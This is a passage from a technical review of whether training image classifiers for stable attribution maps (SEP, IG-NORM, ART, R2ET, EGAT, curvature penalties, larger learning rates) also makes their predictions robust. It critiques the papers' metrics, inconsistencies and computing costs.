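| Convolutional, positive SEP | 64.94% | 35.25% | 3.565 | 1.269 | 0.36 |
| Convolutional, negative SEP | 64.56% | 34.86% | 19.002 | 7.590 | 0.40 |

On ResNet18, the final loss of the negative-SEP network is more than four times that of the positive-SEP network, but their adversarial accuracies differ by at most 0.6 points. An accuracy gap that small could come from the choice of 10,000 test images alone. Adding SEP to TRADES gave the same pattern. With $\alpha = 5$ on the convolutional network, positive SEP had a final loss of 2.285 and an adversarial accuracy of 33.85%, while negative SEP had a final loss of 12.424 and an adversarial accuracy of 34.07%.

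Chen, Huang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness "may not be strongly correlated" and that one can influence attribution robustness without altering prediction robustness. Tiejin Chen's web summary makes a stronger claim: "Robust classification does not buy robust explanations." That claim fits poorly with the TRADES series, in which networks with more robust predictions always scored better on attributions too.

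### What the final loss measures

Suppose two networks each spread a total attribution of 1 over four pixels. The first gives the attacked picture the map (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) and the target picture the map (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3), which are 0.2 apart. If the attack doesn't change the attacked picture's map, the final loss is also 0.2. The second network's maps are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), which are 1.41 apart. The attack changes the attacked picture's map to (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5), halfway to the target map, which leaves a loss of 0.71. By the final loss, the second network is far more robust, even though the attack changed only that network's map.

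Something like this probably happened with SEP. According to Chen, Huang and colleagues' illustrations, positive SEP makes a network rely on more pixels, adversarial training makes it rely on few, and negative SEP on fewer still. Attribution maps concentrated on a few pixels tend to be far apart before any attack.

This assumes that each map adds up to a fixed total, as in Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues' experiments. The 2024 paper doesn't state whether it normalises its maps. If the loss is a mean squared difference, the losses on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet suggest that it does. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, so the average score in a normalised map is about 0.001, and its square is about $10^{-6}$. The ordinary ResNet18's starting loss is $1.4 \times 10^{-6}$. TinyImageNet pictures have four times as many pixels, which should make the ordinary network's starting loss about 16 times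 smaller, and it is actually 12 times smaller. But the ImageNet losses are too large for normalised maps at the usual 224 by 224 pixels. If the maps aren't normalised, the problem is worse, because a network could raise its score just by having larger gradients.

Dividing by the starting loss removes much of this effect and changes the ranking of the networks. On ResNet18, plain adversarial training and positive SEP have nearly equal ratios, 0.68 and 0.67, although their final losses differ by a factor of 2.7. Negative SEP, the most robust by final loss, has a ratio of only 0.52. On the convolutional network, ordinary training has the best ratio of the four.

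The pattern is the same across different SEP weights. Between $\lambda = -3{,}000$ and $\lambda = 50{,}000$, the convolutional network's final loss varies by a factor of six, but the ratio only ranges from 0.36 to 0.40. Chen, Huang and colleagues also attacked the Integrated Gradients maps of the same two SEP networks. The final losses were 2.404 for positive and 10.923 for negative SEP, and both ratios were 0.64. So on this network SEP mostly changed the initial distance between the maps, with little effect on the fraction of that distance an attacker could close.

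The ratio isn't a proper measure of attribution robustness either. It divides one average by another and counts only movement towards the target, so a map that changed completely in some other direction would still look robust. A user cares about the distance between the maps of the same picture before and after the attack, which the paper's tables don't include.

The paper also reports some results inconsistently. It gives two final losses for the adversarially trained convolutional network, 6.906 and 6.206, and the second is identical to the ordinary network's. For the positive-SEP version, it gives 1.269 in one place and 1.605 in another, with the same accuracies. These could be copying errors or variation between runs of the attack, but in either case small differences between ratios mean little.

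#### Which sign trains for stable attributions?

Positive SEP is a form of attribution-robust training, at least for random noise, but it is the least robust of the three adversarially trained versions as measured by final loss.

The noise may be part of the reason. The paper describes it as standard Gaussian and gives no scaling factor. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this noise shifts a typical pixel by about 1, roughly 32 times the attacker's 8/255. The picture would be almost unrecognisable, and a network could keep its map unchanged only by producing similar maps for nearly all inputs. That would also explain the low starting loss. The experiment is worth repeating with noise of about the attacker's size.

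### Did adversarial accuracy stay the same?

The main comparisons cover 19 combinations of network and dataset. In 12 of them, the adversarial accuracies of plain adversarial training, positive SEP and negative SEP lie within one percentage point of each other. The other seven include some large gaps. For MobileNet on CIFAR-10, negative SEP lowered adversarial accuracy from 23.81% to 15.30%. For ResNet18 on Fashion-MNIST, positive and negative SEP both lowered it by about 10 percentage points.

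These exceptions don't support a link between the two kinds of robustness, because positive SEP had higher adversarial accuracy than negative SEP in four of the seven cases and lower in three. But the exceptions do contradict the paper's description of adversarial accuracy as very similar on all datasets and networks. The results also depend on the attribution method. When SEP used plain gradient maps on ResNet18, adversarial accuracy rose from 29.09% to 37.69% with a positive weight and to 32.28% with a negative one.

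The Fashion-MNIST results for the convolutional network can't be right as measures of robustness:

| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional network | Natural accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62.85% | 73.98% |
| Positive SEP | 69.88% | 86.81% |
| Negative SEP | 62.75% | 76.89% |

An attacker can always leave a picture unchanged, so the true worst-case accuracy can't exceed the natural accuracy, but here the attack raised the network's accuracy. One possible cause is that the attack uses the true label to compute its perturbation, and a network trained on such perturbations can learn to infer the label from them. The same thing seems to have happened to the network that Chan and colleagues trained with a one-step attack. The large perturbation budget may also have contributed. Chen, Huang and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST, three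 times the budget in the IG-NORM study.

In the headline result on ResNet18, negative SEP left adversarial accuracy about the same but lowered natural accuracy from 67.22% to 39.17%. Under attack, the plain adversarially trained network therefore lost more than half of its correct answers, while the negative-SEP network lost only a quarter. The lower natural accuracy also complicates the comparison of attribution maps. *Rethinking Robustness* found that older attribution-robustness metrics gave different scores and rankings of attribution methods on well-trained and deliberately poorly trained networks. On MNIST, SmoothGrad moved from second place to first on the poorly trained network.

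Negative SEP may also cause gradient masking, because it rewards gradients that change quickly from one input to the next, which are harder for an attacker to follow. Adversarial accuracy here is measured with ten steps of PGD, and the attack on the maps also uses gradients, so masking could make both attacks fail and the network look more robust than it is. Running a gradient-free attack on the predictions and restarting the map attack several times would show how much of the robustness is real.

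### The term without adversarial training

Every SEP network in these experiments also trained on adversarial images, through either PGD-based adversarial training or TRADES. Chen, Huang and colleagues mention that SEP works with ordinary training too, but they give results only for these combinations. The experiments therefore test whether changing the maps matters only in networks that already have an adversarial loss. They leave open the claim behind IG-NORM and ART, that training for stable attributions makes an ordinary network more robust.

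The answers to these two questions can differ a lot. Ganz and colleagues' alignment loss made a ResNet-18 substantially more robust on its own, but added less than a point under an $\ell_2$ attack when combined with adversarial training. Had they tested only the combination, they might have concluded that alignment barely affects robustness. SEP also needs a test on its own, with $L(x)$ in place of $L(x^*)$ and a positive weight. The closest result to such a test is the 15.15% adversarial accuracy of Singh and colleagues' penalty on gradient change, which suggests that SEP alone might give a modest gain.

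### Smoothing the map after training

One can also separate the two properties without training anything. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues leave the network as it is and compute its attribution map from a copy in which softplus replaces ReLU. The smaller the softplus parameter $\beta$, the smoother the copy. The second derivative of softplus is at most $\beta/4$, so going from $\beta = 100$ to $\beta = 1$ lowers this limit from 25 to 0.25. They prove that, for a normalised gradient map $n$ and two inputs $p$ and $q$ with the same output,

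$$\|n(p) - n(q)\| \le \beta\, C\, d(p, q),$$

where $C$ depends on the weights and $d$ is the length of the shortest path between the inputs along which the output stays constant. That path can be much longer than the straight line, so two nearly identical pictures can still have very different maps.

With $\beta$ around 1, the smoothed map of a manipulated picture looked like the original map again. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed map directly, but in 100 such attacks the smoothed maps were much more robust than the unsmoothed ones.

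The predicted class still comes from the original ReLU network, so its adversarial accuracy doesn't change. A network with 0% adversarial accuracy can have quite stable attribution maps this way.

Completeness doesn't prevent this, because the smoothed IG map adds up to the output of the softplus copy. Keeping that map stable limits changes in the copy's output, but the predictions come from the trained network. Using the copy for predictions as well would be a different experiment, since its outputs can differ a lot from the trained network's.

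SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of a picture, also doesn't change the model's predictions. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves that, with enough noise, the guaranteed limit on how much the SmoothGrad map can change is always lower than the limit for the plain gradient map. Protecting the map against larger changes to the picture takes proportionally more noise.

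These results show that a network can have stable maps without stable predictions. They provide little evidence about whether training a network for stable maps changes its predictions, because the experiments never change the network.

### Training smoother networks

*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) changes the training without using adversarial pictures. It starts from the fact that the output's second derivatives limit how fast the gradient map can change. If the size of the matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian $H$, never exceeds $H^*$, then the map changes by at most $H^*$ times the length of the path between two inputs.

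They lower the Hessian in three ways: weight decay, which keeps the weights small; softplus in place of ReLU during training; and a direct penalty on $\|H\|_F^2$, the sum of the squared second derivatives. Computing all of these would need one backward pass per pixel. They estimate the sum instead from a random vector $v$ with independent standard Gaussian entries, using

$$\|H\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\,\big\|\nabla_x\big(v^\top \nabla_x f(x)\big)\big\|^2 .$$

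An experiment on CIFAR-10 measured the correlation between attribution maps before and after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range. With all three techniques together, the average correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.73 for gradient maps and from 0.53 to 0.82 for integrated gradients (IG).

This method trains for robust attributions without an adversarial loss or perturbed images, so it is suited to a clean test of the side effect. However, the main experiments measure only map similarity and natural accuracy, and don't attack the predictions. There is reason to expect some gain in prediction robustness, because CURE achieves one by lowering curvature too. But CURE lowers the curvature of the loss, while this method uses the Hessian of the predicted class's output. The gradient of that output can be stable and still large, in which case a small perturbation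 could change the prediction.

Random noise is also a much weaker test than an attribution attack, so the correlations may overstate how robust the maps are.

*Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (2022) likewise replaces adversarial training with regularizers, here designed to keep the most important features at the top of the ranking. It reports better stability against attacks on explanations and derives a theoretical connection to certified robustness. Attacking its networks' predictions would be another easy way to test whether training for stable attributions also makes predictions more robust.

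### A necessary link and an average correlation

Several counterexamples rule out a necessary link between prediction robustness and attribution robustness. The linear classifier with 1,000 inputs keeps its attribution ranking while its prediction flips, and post-hoc smoothing stabilizes a network's attribution maps but leaves its predictions fragile. Conversely, the targeted attack finds images whose attribution maps change completely while the network's output barely changes. These results don't contradict the completeness bound, and SEP doesn't test that bound, because the explanation loss measures a different quantity.

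An average correlation depends on which networks are included. In the TRADES series, the rank correlation between adversarial accuracy and final explanation loss is exactly 1. Replacing the final loss with the share of the distance that remains after the attack changes the correlation to −0.18. With only seven networks, the −0.18 is weak evidence, but the choice of measure can clearly determine whether the two kinds of robustness appear correlated.

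The two kinds of robustness can also be correlated without either causing the other. If adversarial training improves both, they will be correlated across a mix of ordinary and adversarially trained networks. SEP could then change the maps without changing adversarial accuracy, and that correlation would remain. The 2024 experiment is therefore better evidence about cause than about correlation, despite the paper's title, and it applies only to networks already trained with an adversarial loss.

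Work from 2026 mostly builds on the link instead of testing it. Wang and colleagues, for example, assume it. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) adds an explanation objective to adversarial training, which again mixes the effects of the two. It criticizes earlier methods because a very stable attribution map may still point to a misleading region.

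Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues trained 120 networks with the same architecture and no adversarial images, using different combinations of weight decay, softplus smoothing and Hessian penalty. These networks would be well suited to properly measuring the correlation between attribution robustness and prediction robustness. Running AutoAttack and an untargeted attribution attack on each one would show whether networks with more stable attribution maps also have more robust predictions, and whether any such relation remains after accounting for gradient size.

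## Cost measurements: accuracy, computing time and what they buy

Stabilising attribution maps can lower natural accuracy by several points and add hundreds of gradient calculations per picture, but choosing a better learning rate can stabilise them without either drawback. The more demanding methods usually make predictions somewhat more robust too, largely because they also train on perturbed pictures. The study that tested the learning rate did not measure prediction robustness, so least is known about this side effect for that method.

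### Losses in natural accuracy

On Fashion-MNIST, IG-NORM lowered natural accuracy from 90.86% to 85.13%, so its user accepts about 57 more mistakes per 1,000 unperturbed pictures.

The table gives the points of natural accuracy that each method lost compared with ordinary training of the same network.

| Data and network | Adversarial training | IG-NORM | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.77 | 0.43 | – |
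| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional | 5.13 | 5.73 | – |
| GTSRB, small residual | 0.98 | 1.55 | – |
| GTSRB, WideResNet-28-10 | 1.07 | – | 0.96 |
| Flower, small residual | 2.94 | 1.47 | – |
| Flower, WideResNet-28-10 | 1.27 | – | 0.70 |
| SVHN, WideResNet-40-2 | 2.82 | – | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 7.94 | – | 5.42 |

Except on SVHN, the accuracy loss depends more on the dataset than on the method. The two methods tested on each dataset both lost more than 5 points on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but less than one point on MNIST. ART's loss on SVHN is about 50 of the 26,032 test images, which could easily be chance.

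ART seems to offer a better trade-off than adversarial training, but it also kept fewer predictions under attack, so part of the saving reflects a weaker defence.

### Where the computing time goes

Each update in ordinary training takes one forward pass, which computes the loss, and one backward pass, which computes how the loss depends on each parameter. Adversarial training with ten PGD steps adds ten forward and ten backward passes to find the perturbed images, so each update takes about eleven times as long.

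An attribution penalty adds computation to each of these steps, because the penalty itself contains a gradient. For example, the one-parameter model $f(x) = \theta x^2$ has the gradient map $2\theta x$. Adjusting $\theta$ to change this map requires the map's derivative with respect to $\theta$, which is the second derivative $2x$. In a deep network, this means running a backward pass through the calculations of an earlier backward pass and keeping the intermediate results of both in memory.

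IG multiplies the work again, because training with 50 segments computes 50 gradients per picture and differentiates all of them a second time. The inner attack repeats this with fewer segments at every step. *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, a NeurIPS 2024 paper, reports that Chen and colleagues' training uses 40 attack steps. With 5 or 10 segments per step, the attack needs 200 or 400 gradients per picture, and the 50 for the weight update bring the total to 250 or 450. Adversarial training with the same number of steps needs 40 input gradients for its attack and no second derivatives.

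Training for stable attributions can also reduce accuracy indirectly, by limiting the size of the network. Chen and colleagues found training very unstable in deeper networks, and they used small ones. On the flower photographs, the ordinary WideResNet's natural accuracy was 7.15 points higher than the ordinary small network's, a larger difference than the accuracy lost to any training method on that dataset. If a method only works on a small network, the total loss can therefore be much larger than the loss measured on that network. Larger networks aren't ruled out, since Sarkar and colleagues did train a WideResNet with IG-based penalties.

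### A larger learning rate instead of a penalty

Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that ordinary training can produce stable gradient maps if the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, is large enough. They compared seven ways of training or modifying a ResNet-50 on Imagenette. A lower sensitivity means a more stable map.

| ResNet-50 on Imagenette | Natural accuracy | Sensitivity | Extra work per update |
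|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, learning rate 0.005 | 77% | 0.61 | none |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | one more forward and backward pass |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | one more forward and backward pass |
| Explicit curvature regularization | 84% | 0.11 | second derivatives, about four times the cost |
| Softplus in place of ReLU during training | 75% | 0.10 | none |
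| Softplus swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 | none |
| Ordinary training, learning rate 0.5 | 83% | 0.10 | none |

Sharpness-aware minimisation trains the network to keep its loss low even when its parameters change slightly. The explicit regularizer penalises the size of the input gradient.

Training with the large learning rate produced maps as stable as those of the most stable usable networks and raised accuracy by 6 points. Stable maps therefore need not reduce natural accuracy, and the accuracy losses on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 must come from another part of those methods, most likely the training on perturbed pictures.

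#### Why the learning rate matters

Suppose that the loss near a minimum is $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\theta^2$, where $\kappa$ is the curvature. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1 - \eta\kappa$. The parameter settles at the minimum only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so the curvature must be below $2/\eta$. This limit is 400 for a learning rate of 0.005 and 4 for a learning rate of 0.5, so training with a large learning rate can settle only in flat minima.

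This concerns the parameters, whereas attribution maps depend on the input. The first layer connects the two because it multiplies parameters by inputs. For a network $z = h(wx)$ with one weight and one input, the derivatives are $\partial z/\partial x = w\,h'(wx)$ and $\partial z/\partial w = x\,h'(wx)$, so

$$\frac{x^2}{w^2}\left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial w}\right)^2 .$$

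An output that depends only weakly on the weight also depends only weakly on the input, unless the weight is much larger than the input. In a deep network the equation becomes an inequality, with a factor $c(x)$ in place of $x^2/w^2$. Near the end of training, products of the output's first derivatives account for most of the curvature of the loss. Mehrpanah and colleagues combine these steps to derive an upper limit on input curvature of about $2/(\eta\,c(x))$.

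The argument assumes a constant learning rate, training close to convergence, and a factor $c(x)$ that doesn't fall as the learning rate rises. However, the paper's experiments let the learning rate decay, and the assumption about $c(x)$ was checked only on a three-layer network trained on MNIST. Even under these assumptions, the result holds only on average, so a particular network trained at a higher rate may still have higher curvature.

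#### Were the predictions more robust too?

There is reason to expect more robust predictions as a side effect, because the inequality limits the size of the input gradient as well as its rate of change, and a network whose gradients are small relative to its margins resists small perturbations. Mehrpanah and colleagues observed smaller gradients at higher learning rates, but none of their experiments, including those in the appendix, measures adversarial accuracy. Their sensitivity score can't replace that measurement because it normalises the maps, which discards the size of the gradient.

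The comparison with adversarial training is not very informative either, because that baseline was extremely weak. On the ResNet-50, its perturbation budget was 0.0001, with pixel values scaled to a standard deviation of 1. A common budget, 8/255, is usually a little over 0.1 on that scale. With a budget as small as 0.0001, the loss on the perturbed picture is almost the same as the loss on the clean one. Adding the two roughly doubles the loss, which has about the same effect as doubling the learning rate. According to the paper's theory, this alone should make the maps more stable, so the drop from 0.61 to 0.21 may have little to do with adversarial pictures.

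#### How general is the saving?

The ranking changed on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Sensitivity was 0.35 with ordinary training, 0.24 with the large learning rate and 0.18 with adversarial training. The explicit regularizer raised sensitivity to 0.57.

IG maps, which most of the earlier studies used, had less room to improve. On Imagenette, the large learning rate lowered their sensitivity from 0.10 to 0.05, but on CIFAR-10 it raised sensitivity from 0.11 to 0.14. These scores all come from an attack of only ten steps, so they may understate how much the maps can change.

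Many users will save less than the baseline suggests. Mehrpanah and colleagues chose its low learning rate so that every competing method would still train. The high rate also gave better accuracy, so someone tuning for accuracy alone might have chosen it anyway and obtained the steadier maps without looking for them.

On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, a larger learning rate raised natural accuracy from 67% to 73% and lowered the sensitivity of gradient maps from 0.11 to 0.07, but only when the learning rate in the final layer was ten times lower. Attention maps became less stable, with the sensitivity of attention rollout, which combines the attention of all layers, rising from 0.12 to 0.35. Mehrpanah and colleagues then removed the normalisation that makes attention weights sum to 1. In this modified network, the larger learning rate lowered rollout sensitivity from 0.29 to 0.17, which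 is still worse than the 0.12 of the unmodified network at the low learning rate. The modification also prevents users from starting with pretrained weights.

### Stable rankings without an attack

*Training for Stable Explanation for Free* avoids the inner attack. To protect the $k$ highest-ranked features, its method, R2ET, sorts the features by their attributions $I_1, I_2, \dots$ and minimises

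$$L(x) - \lambda_1 \sum_{i \le k}\ \sum_{j > k}\big(I_i(x) - I_j(x)\big) + \lambda_2\,\|H(x)\| .$$

The middle term widens the gap between the top features and the rest. The last term penalises the Hessian $H$, which controls how quickly the gaps can close. If two features' attributions differ by 0.2 and their rates of change never differ by more than 4, the features can't swap ranks until the input has moved by at least $0.2/4 = 0.05$. R2ET estimates the last term from gradients at two nearby points, so the method adds two backward passes to each update instead of a 40-step attack.

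On CIFAR-10, an attack on the pixel ranking left 66.5% of the top 50 pixels in place for an ordinary network and 75.0% for one trained with R2ET, which combines a second-derivative penalty with a gap term. The penalty alone gave 77.1% and the gap term alone 67.3%, so the gain came from lower curvature, as in the method of Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues. On MNIST, both terms helped, raising the figure from 59.0% for the ordinary network to 82.8% with the gap term alone, 85.2% with the penalty alone and 85.7% with both.

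The drop in predictive performance appears small, but this is partly because the researchers left out networks with larger drops. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an AUC of 0.87, and they reported other networks only if their AUC was at least 0.86.

Stability gained for one attribution method doesn't always carry over to another. On a census dataset, R2ET raised the share of surviving top features from 87.6% to 92.1% for gradient maps but lowered it from 71.8% to 54.0% for IG maps.

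The main experiments attack feature rankings, not predicted classes. The baseline called adversarial training also defends rankings, so it isn't a substitute for Mądry and colleagues' method. The lower curvature that the objective encourages should make predictions more robust, but its gap term rewards a steep response to the top features, which makes a prediction easier to change unless the margin grows as well.

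### Adversarial training with guided explanations

*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (March 2026) adds work to training. Its method, EGAT, trains the network to keep its predictions and attribution maps similar on clean and attacked pictures. It also pushes each map towards a guide image and trains on blends of two pictures of the same class. The maps come from Grad-CAM, which scores coarse regions of the picture.

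The experiments used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and eight datasets, four of everyday objects and four of wildlife photographed by automatic cameras. The attack was PGD with ten steps and a perturbation budget of 0.02, or about 5/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Compared with ordinary training, EGAT raised average natural accuracy across the eight datasets from 84.8% to 85.7% and average adversarial accuracy from 13.1% to 56.5%.

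The guide image explains little of that rise. Without the guidance, average adversarial accuracy was 58.1%, slightly higher than with the full method. Without the adversarial part, it stayed low on most datasets. On SUN09, a set of everyday scenes, it was 7.42%, compared with 7.04% for ordinary training. These experiments don't isolate the effect of the map-stability term, because the version without guidance still contains it. Removing only that term would show whether stabilising the maps helps predictions.

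The reported 16% increase in training time per epoch is surprisingly small. Even one attack step needs another forward and backward pass, so 16% can hardly be the increase over ordinary training unless loading the images took up most of the time. The baseline is more likely another specialised method.

#### IG-NORM on a larger network

The same experiments also tested IG-NORM, a competing method. It had lower adversarial accuracy than ordinary training on six of the eight datasets. On LabelMe, another set of everyday objects, it had 1.88% against 4.24% for ordinary training. It did much better than ordinary training on the other two datasets, with 76.54% against 38.51% on Caltech101 and 36.03% against 9.82% at one camera location.

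In the 2019 study, IG-NORM made predictions far more robust than ordinary training did on every dataset. The new results weaken the claim that this carries over to larger pretrained networks, but they don't refute it. The EGAT researchers ran IG-NORM as a baseline for their own method, and it may have trained badly in such a deep network. They also didn't report a score for how stable the IG maps became. If the training didn't stabilise the maps, the comparison doesn't test whether stable maps make predictions more robust.

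### Stable maps and correct maps

A method that returned the same attribution map for every picture would have a perfect stability score, but the map would contain no information about any particular picture. Chen and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that a robust attribution is not necessarily correct.

A linear model also has the same gradient map for every picture, and *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (2021) counts that map as robust to any manipulation. The map is correct because it consists of the model's weights. In a deep network, the pixels that matter to the prediction differ between pictures, so a constant map would be wrong for most of them.

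Mehrpanah and colleagues' results include two examples close to this extreme. The ResNet-50 with softplus swapped in after training has a sensitivity of 0.00, so its maps are stable, but its accuracy is 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. The attention layers of the ordinary transformer on Imagenette had an average entropy of 5.26, just below the maximum of 5.27 for perfectly even attention. Such maps hardly change under attack, but they barely favour any part of the picture.

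EGAT's evaluation tests whether an attribution map is correct by measuring how far the predicted probability falls when the highlighted region is removed, and how much of it remains when only that region is kept. If the map is correct, the probability should fall a lot in the first test and little in the second. The guidance in EGAT is meant to make maps more meaningful, but it often made them worse by these measures. Full EGAT did better than the version without guidance on four of the eight datasets in the first test and on two in the second.

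The choice of guide may explain this. EGAT uses a greyscale copy of the picture, which needs no human annotation but gives high targets to bright pixels. For a black dog in snow, it would direct the map towards the snow. Masks drawn by people require more labour but give better explanations. With them, accuracy on VOC2007, a dataset the network had not trained on, rose from 46.59% to 56.80%.

### What each payment buys

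If stable maps and stable predictions come from one shared property, such as small gradients with low curvature, training for that property once produces both. The clearest case is the equivalence that Chalasani and colleagues prove for one-layer networks. Among the deep networks, ART on traffic signs comes closest, since it nearly matched adversarial training on both kinds of accuracy and had steadier maps.

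Most of the other results seem to show more stable attributions than adversarial training gives, with slightly lower accuracy and more computing time. Under attack, Sarkar and colleagues' small network on Fashion-MNIST kept 35 more of its top 100 pixels than the adversarially trained one. Its natural accuracy was 0.3 points lower and its adversarial accuracy 1.4 points lower, and it took longer to train. On traffic signs, the gain was 8 pixels and the losses were 0.02 and 0.9 points. This is a good trade for someone who needs both predictions and attributions to be robust and must show the attribution maps to others. Adversarial training alone is the better choice for someone who only needs the right class under attack, because the added attribution training slightly weakened the predictions on these datasets.

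A method can also stabilize attributions with little extra computing time or loss of accuracy, but leave the predictions as fragile as before. Smoothing only the map, as Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues do, certainly has this result. The SEP experiments suggest the same for networks that already have adversarial training, though their measure of stability is doubtful. A user who faces no attacker and only wants similar maps for nearly identical pictures may need nothing more.

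It isn't yet clear whether a large learning rate makes predictions more robust as well as making gradient maps steadier. The smaller gradients it produces suggest that it might, but ordinary networks in the earlier studies mostly had adversarial accuracies near zero at a perturbation size of 8/255, so any gain may be visible only at much smaller sizes. Running AutoAttack at several perturbation sizes on Mehrpanah and colleagues' two ordinary ResNet-50s, one trained at a learning rate of 0.005 and the other at 0.5, would test this. Until then, a user who raises the learning rate can expect steadier gradient maps and possibly better accuracy, but can't count on protection against an attacker.
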